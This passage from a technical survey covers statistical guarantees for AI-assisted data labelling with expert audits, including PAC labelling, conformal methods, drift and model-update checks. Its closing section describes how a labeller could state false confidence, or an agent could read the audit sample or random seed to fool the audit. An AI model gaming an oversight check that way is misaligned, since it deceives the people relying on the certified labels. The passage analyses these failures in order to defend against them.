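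For PAC labelling, such drift raises both the apparent saving and the true error. In the five-band example, the model mislabels 1,270 of 10,000 articles. If an otherwise perfect expert accepts half of the wrong labels they see, the audit finds only half of the model's mistakes. With a 5% target and an ideal threshold, the model labels 9,325 articles and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The expert sees the other 675, which contain 270 wrong suggestions, and accepts 135 of those. The saving appears to be 93% instead of 81%, but 11.4% of the finished labels are wrong, only slightly less than the 12.7% that would be wrong if the model had labelled every article.

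The model's suggestions need to be hidden from the expert both during the audit and when the expert labels the articles above the threshold. If they were hidden only during the audit, the threshold would be right, and the model would label 8,075 articles with 500 mistakes. But the model is also wrong on 770 of the remaining 1,925 articles, and an expert who accepted half of those wrong suggestions would bring the true error to 8.9%.

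In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, blind labelling would have taken no extra time. It could add many hours where checking is much quicker than labelling, for example when the model has already highlighted a dosage that the expert would otherwise have to find in a long trial protocol. If checking took half as long as labelling, blind labelling would double the expert's hours. A group without that time could have the expert label a random sample of a few hundred articles blind and compare those labels with the assisted ones, which would at least measure how far the model's suggestions shift the expert's labels.

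### When the model is better than the expert

Expert labels can also make a dataset worse. Suppose the model in the five-band example has a 12.7% error rate on a yes-or-no question, and the only available expert is wrong 15% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's. The table uses ideal thresholds and ignores the audit.

| Policy | True error |
|---|---|
| The expert labels everything | 15.0% |
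| The model labels everything | 12.7% |
| PAC labelling with a 5% target | 10.6% |
| The model labels the first four bands, the expert the fifth | 7.7% |

The expert is still useful in the fifth band, where the model is wrong 40% of the time. But PAC labelling lets the model label only 3,177 articles, because the expert's mistakes use up nearly all of the 500 permitted errors. The group would believe that 5% of the labels were wrong, when more than 10% were. With a stricter target of 1%, the expert would label about 9,350 articles and the true error would rise to 14.1%. It would also no longer be safe to replace the model's labels with the expert's in the audited articles below the threshold.

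A group that uses the expert's labels as the answer key can't discover that a model is more accurate than the expert, so it needs an outside measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise training methods against faults such as deception and sycophancy. AI agents worked on the same faults, and their best methods beat the researchers' on benchmarks.

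This result is consistent with *TASTE*, where the models did worse than people, because the tasks differ. *TASTE* scores models on how well they predict researchers' preferences. If a model preferred a proposal because it correctly predicted that the experiment would succeed, but the researchers expected it to fail, *TASTE* would count the model's choice as wrong.

### Better reference labels

The most familiar remedy is to ask several experts to label each item and take the majority label. If three experts are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. In the five-band example, this would take about 9,200 expert labels instead of 3,070, nearly as many as one expert would need to label everything. If half of each expert's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that all three share, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%.

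Rechecking only the items on which the expert and the model disagree takes much less work. In this section's first example, an adjudicator would check up to 500 articles. They would find 320 expert mistakes if the model was right wherever the expert was wrong, but none if the model made the same mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues reduced this risk by using several models, but their method still misses an error in the key if every model gives the same wrong answer. The adjudicator should not know which label came from the model. Deciding by discussion assumes that people will follow the better argument rather than the more senior person.

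Experiments and machine checks avoid human opinion at the last step. In the protein task of Candès and colleagues, the reference was a structure measured in a laboratory, and for a mathematical proof it can be a program that verifies every line. The check must still match the question. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what they intended. A method can also raise a score without fixing the fault, so Chen and colleagues tested their best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against.

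Finally, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each labeller is from the way their labels agree, without knowing any true label. Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979. For yes-or-no labels and labellers who are equally accurate on both answers, three labellers are enough. Write $p_A$ for the accuracy of labeller A and $a_{AB}$ for the share of items on which A and B agree. If their mistakes are independent, then

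$$2a_{AB}-1 = (2p_A-1)(2p_B-1)$$

Suppose two experts agree with each other on 82% of articles, and the model agrees with each of them on 86%. The three equations then have only one solution in which both experts and the model do better than chance, with each expert right 90% of the time and the model right 95% of the time. An audit by either expert would have put the model's error rate at 14%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%.

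The calculation goes wrong if two of the three tend to make the same mistakes, because it treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. It could rate two language models trained on similar data as reliable, and the human expert who disagreed with both as careless. Choi and colleagues likewise extend their audit formulas to human checkers who make mistakes. But any such correction needs error rates, which a group can learn only from better labels or from assumptions about how the mistakes are related.

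## Whether the guarantee survives new data, new models and early stopping

Suppose the group certified in April that at most 5% of the labels on its 10,000 articles were wrong. Those labels are fixed, so nothing that happens later can make them less accurate. But the April audit doesn't cover another 10,000 articles collected in May, a new version of the model, or a later audit that the group ends as soon as the saving looks good.

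### What is random in each guarantee

Candès and colleagues treat everything except the audit draw as fixed, so the 95% is the probability that the draw leads to a safe threshold for that one list of articles. A guarantee from an April audit doesn't cover an article published in May, because that article could not have been drawn.

HyPAC and Conformal Labeling treat the items themselves as random too:

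| Method | What is random | What stays within the target |
|---|---|---|
| PAC labelling | The audit draw | The error of this dataset, in at least 95% of audits |
| HyPAC | The audited questions | The expected error on questions from the same source, in at least 95% of audits |
| Conformal Labeling | The audited and the unaudited items | The error among kept labels, averaged over all audits and datasets |

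Both methods assume that the audited items and the later ones come independently from the same source. A random audit ensures this for the rest of the pool, but not if the group applies the threshold to items from outside the pool.

Even if the source never changes, the error in a single batch can exceed a limit on the expected error. In the five-band example with 500 draws, the threshold has a true error of about 3.6%. If the group used it on 200 new articles a day, then on roughly one day in ten more than 5% of the finished labels would be wrong.

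A change in the source of the articles can do far more damage. Suppose a new satirical site supplies 1,000 of May's 10,000 articles, and the model labels them all wrongly with high confidence. At least 10% of the finished labels would be wrong, and the April audit would not show it.

### Tests on brightened photographs

Huang et al. and Zeng et al. both tested what happens when the data change. They set their cutoffs on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then labelled copies brightened at five levels of severity. Conformal Labeling used ResNet-34. HyPAC used ResNet-34, the better ResNet-152 and an expert, at assumed costs of 1, 2 and 8. The table gives the results for a 5% target.

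| Severity | ResNet-34's accuracy | Conformal Labeling: error among kept labels | HyPAC: error over all images | HyPAC: cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 20.7% |

The method that Huang and colleagues call robust had an average error above the target at every level. With a 10% target, the average error was about 11.7%. HyPAC's average error stayed below both targets, but the shift reduced its saving.

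The two methods count errors differently, which may explain much of this. HyPAC measures error over all images, so its error can fall when more of them go to the expert. By that measure, Conformal Labeling's error fell from 2.8% without brightening to 1.7% at the highest severity, where it kept labels for about 30% of the images.

Neither paper has a proof for this situation, and the results depended on how brightness affects ResNet. At the highest severity, 47% of ResNet-34's labels were wrong, compared with 27% on ordinary photographs. If the wrong labels had kept their usual spread of uncertainty scores, the error among the kept labels would have been about 8.8%. It was only 5.6% because the model's uncertainty scores rose on the images it got wrong. A language model that takes satire literally may show no such rise. HyPAC's results are also averages, and with an average error of 9.9%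 against a 10% target, many individual runs could have exceeded the target.

Some changes can be corrected without new expert labels. If only the mix of classes changes, the group can reweight the old audit. Suppose 35% of April's articles leaned left, and the model labelled 80% of those left, along with 10% of the others. In May it labels 45% of all articles left. The true share $s$ then solves

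$$0.8s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.45$$

which gives 50%. Each left-leaning article in the April audit should therefore count $0.50/0.35 = 1.43$ times, and each of the others 0.77 times.

This only works if left-leaning articles look the same to the model in both months. If the topics have changed and the model now recognises 60% of left-leaning articles, the true share is 70%, but the calculation still gives 50%. The weights are also estimates. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) shows that prediction sets built with estimated weights can contain the true label less often than the intended 90% when there are only 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled items. Its method computes a range for each weight instead, which restores the guarantee at any sample size but still requires each class to look the same as before.

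A new audit of the May articles needs no such assumption, and in the five-band example it adds only 355 labels to the expert's work.

### When the company updates the model

A new version of the model may be better or worse than the old one, and the group would like to know which without repeating the whole audit. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that if both versions give an article the same label, they are both right or both wrong. That article can't contribute to any difference in their error rates, whatever the expert would say. With zero-one loss, the change in error over $n$ articles is

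$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ \hat{Y}_i^{\text{new}} \ne \hat{Y}_i^{\text{old}}} \left[\ell(Y_i,\hat{Y}_i^{\text{new}}) - \ell(Y_i,\hat{Y}_i^{\text{old}})\right], \qquad |\Delta| \le \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of articles on which the versions disagree. The group can measure $\rho$ by running both versions, without any expert labels. If they disagree on 80 of 10,000 articles, the error can't have risen by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the expert labels those 80 and finds the new version right on 50, the old one right on 20 and both wrong on 10, the error has fallen by exactly 0.3 points.

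Balachandran's method, DISCERN, applies this to a stream of new items. It approves an update without expert labels if an upper confidence bound on $\rho$ is below the tolerance $\varepsilon$, here the largest acceptable rise in error. Otherwise, it sends a random sample of the disagreements to the expert.

To estimate the change in error to within $\varepsilon$, the group has to know the average change per disagreement to within $\varepsilon/\rho$. That takes on the order of $(\rho/\varepsilon)^2$ labels. Labelling random articles takes on the order of $\rho/\varepsilon^2$, because most of the labels fall on articles where nothing changed. With 5% disagreement ($\rho = 0.05$) and a tolerance of 1 point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), that is 25 labels versus 500, ignoring constants. Balachandran proves that no method in either situation can beat these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

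The experiments used 785 pairs of old and new models. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no expert labels. Where the two models disagreed on more than 1% of items, the median audit took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling random items. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 cases where an update had increased the error by at least 2 points, and it raised none for harmless updates.

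These results probably overstate how well the method would work for checking a new generation of language model. In 715 of the pairs, only the last layer of a classifier changed, and several kinds of update typically changed no labels. The other 70 pairs were versions of small language models, which disagreed on up to 31% of items. In practice, the number of labels needed also grew in proportion to $\rho$ rather than $\rho^2$, at about 200 labels for each percentage point of disagreement. Checking two versions that disagreed on a fifth of the articles would therefore take about 4,000 labels.

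In PAC labelling, an update can also cause problems by changing the model's confidence without changing any labels. Suppose the uncertainty threshold is 0.10 and the update raises the model's confidence on some articles from 85% to 95%. Those articles used to go to the expert and now keep the model's label. Comparing only the predicted labels would miss this change, so the group would have to count every article that moves from the expert to the model as a disagreement.

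Small losses can also add up. With a tolerance of 1 point, ten updates that each raise the error by 0.9 points would all be acceptable, but together they would raise it by 9 points. The group can limit the total by comparing each new version with the original, whose labels it can keep on file.

### Repeated attempts

A 5% chance of failure applies to one audit. If the group labels ten datasets with ten independent audits, and each has the full 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

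$$1-0.95^{10} = 40\%$$

This may be acceptable if the datasets serve different purposes and each has to meet its target only most of the time. It is a bigger problem when the group tries ten models on the same audit sample and keeps the one with the highest saving. If the audit happens to miss a model's mistakes, that model gets a threshold that is too high, and therefore a high saving, so the group tends to pick models for which the audit failed. The chance of failure can then be 5% if the models all make the same mistakes or about 40% if their audits fail independently, and it can't exceed 50%.

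(A group that certifies several losses with one audit doesn't need a correction, because it uses the lowest threshold. Here it uses the most generous result.)

One remedy is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of candidate models. For ten models, the constant in the normal-approximation bound rises from 1.645 to 2.576, and the saving in the five-band example falls from 69.3% to 65.5%. The group could instead choose a model with the first 500 draws and certify it with 500 new ones, which would leave nearly the same saving, about 65.9%. Dividing $\alpha$ is simpler if the group knows in advance how many models it will try, while certifying with new draws also works if the group doesn't know how many it has tried.

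When datasets or model updates keep arriving, Balachandran divides the allowed failure probability among the audits, giving the k-th audit a share proportional to 1/k². If the total is 5%, the first audit gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many audits follow. Even if the model makes no errors, the smallest audit that can certify a 5% error target grows from 69 draws for the first dataset to 158 for the tenth.

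### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking one audit repeatedly also gives a model several chances to pass. With a 5% error target, a model passes under the exact binomial bound after 59 draws with no mistakes, 93 with one, or 124 with two. Used alone, each rule has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose error is just over the limit. But if the group checks at 59 draws, continues to 93 if the model fails, and then to 124 if it fails again, the chance that such a model passes at some point rises from 4.8% to 7.5% and then to 9.3%. More checks would raise it further.

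An anytime-valid bound holds no matter how many times it is checked, and the betting bound already has this property. In the game described earlier, if the true error is at the limit, the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches $20 is at most 5%. The group can therefore look at the gambler's money after every label and stop whenever it likes. If it stops when the gambler has $12, it has proved nothing, but it can resume the game later with the same $12.

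The published PAC algorithm fixes the number of draws in advance, but this isn't necessary with the betting bound. The proof needs the bound to hold only at the ideal threshold, where the betting bound holds simultaneously after every draw. A group could therefore watch the saving grow and end the audit when further draws no longer seemed worthwhile. For a flawless model, allowing early stopping raises the number of draws needed only from 59 to 63. The group still couldn't change the model or its scores partway through, and the normal approximation doesn't allow early stopping at all.

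*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate an average. Language models label every text as it arrives. The method uses the human labels collected so far to predict how uncertain the next text's human label is, and is more likely to send the text to a person when that uncertainty is higher. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A separate gambler bets against each possible value of the average, and the interval contains the values whose gamblers have not reached $20. The user can stop once the interval is narrow enough.

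One test estimated how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. An interval 10 percentage points wide took about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Another test estimated the average political leaning of AllSides articles, scored as 0 for left, 0.5 for centre and 1 for right. An interval 0.10 wide took 483 labels instead of 566.

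All the competing methods also allowed the user to stop at any time, which here requires many more human labels for the same precision. A simple random sample of 385 human labels, with its size fixed in advance and no AI, gives a 95% interval no wider than 0.10 for either quantity. In a simulation with about 2,000 human labels, Gao and colleagues' method gave an interval 0.054 wide if the user could stop at any time and 0.034 wide if the size was fixed. Fixing the sample size in advance is usually better when possible. Stopping early is most useful when nobody can tell beforehand how many labels the job will take.

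The simulations also compared ways of choosing which texts people should label. Choosing texts on which the language models disagreed was much worse than choosing at random, and choosing texts on which the models were uncertain was no better than random. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than random choice. When estimating an average, the value of labelling a text depends on how unpredictable its human label is, and models can disagree about a text that people find easy.

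As with prediction-powered inference, the guarantee covers an average, not individual labels. It also assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the source of the texts doesn't change, so an anytime-valid interval can still fail when the news changes. Balachandran tested this by changing the mix of items during an audit. The 95% interval missed the running average of the change in error in 6.4% of audits when the mix changed gradually and in 15.9% when it changed in sudden bursts. Starting a new interval every 2,000 items reduced the misses to almost none for gradual changes and to 6.5% for bursts.

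### A labeller that misstates its confidence

A model could report high confidence in wrong labels because its training rewarded it for sounding confident or because somebody wants those labels in the dataset. The PAC proof makes no assumption about how the scores arose, so it covers this case as long as all the predictions and scores are fixed before the audit sample is drawn and the expert judges independently.

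Suppose the model in the five-band example also mislabels 300 articles about one company and gives them its lowest uncertainty scores. The lowest band now contains 310 mistakes instead of 10. An audit of 500 articles should still find about 15 of the 300, because it selects articles at random, regardless of their uncertainty scores. The count of mistakes then reaches its limit much earlier, so the model can label only about 4,200 articles instead of 7,283, and the saving falls from 69% to 40%. If there were 600 such mistakes, almost every article would go to the expert.

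The finished dataset meets its target in both cases, so the guarantee holds, although the saving is smaller. Most of the 300 false labels remain in the dataset because they fit within the 500 mistakes the target allows. A dishonest labeller can still choose where the permitted mistakes fall, even though it can't exceed the limit undetected. The group should therefore read the mistakes the audit finds as well as count them, since a pattern such as fifteen confident errors about the same company would be hard to miss.

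A model can also do harm by assigning high uncertainty to correct labels. Candès and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model is always wrong with low uncertainty on one group of items and always right with high uncertainty on another. The expert then has to label the whole second group unnecessarily.

DISCERN and the method of Gao and colleagues tolerate a misleading model for a similar reason. The model's output affects which items a person labels, but every eligible item has a known minimum chance of being chosen, and the weights correct for differences in those chances. Balachandran deliberately reversed the scores used to choose items, and the interval contained the true value in all 48 test runs.

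In practice, the condition most likely to fail is that the predictions are fixed before the audit sample is drawn. If a model has access to the list of 500 articles the expert will check, it can label those correctly and mislabel a fifth of the others. The expert then finds no mistakes, and every label is certified even though about 19% are wrong. An AI agent that runs the labelling script may be able to read the list, or work it out from a random seed written in the code. A group may also draw the audit sample, dislike some of the results and ask the model to label those articles again. To prevent this, the group can save every label and score in a file that nobody can change, and choose the random seed afterwards. This can't protect thresholds for future items, because the model hasn't labelled those items when the audit takes place.

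The expert is no longer independent of the model if they see its suggestion or ask it for help. Balachandran warns against choosing items for review based on user complaints, because the draw is then not random and depends on whether the label was wrong. Missing answers also make the sample less random. If the expert returns 450 of 500 articles and skips the 50 hardest to judge, the model's mistakes are probably concentrated among those 50. The group can keep the guarantee by counting every missing answer as a mistake, but with a 5% target and 500 draws, 50 missing answers would be enough to fail the audit unless most had uncertainty scores above the threshold.
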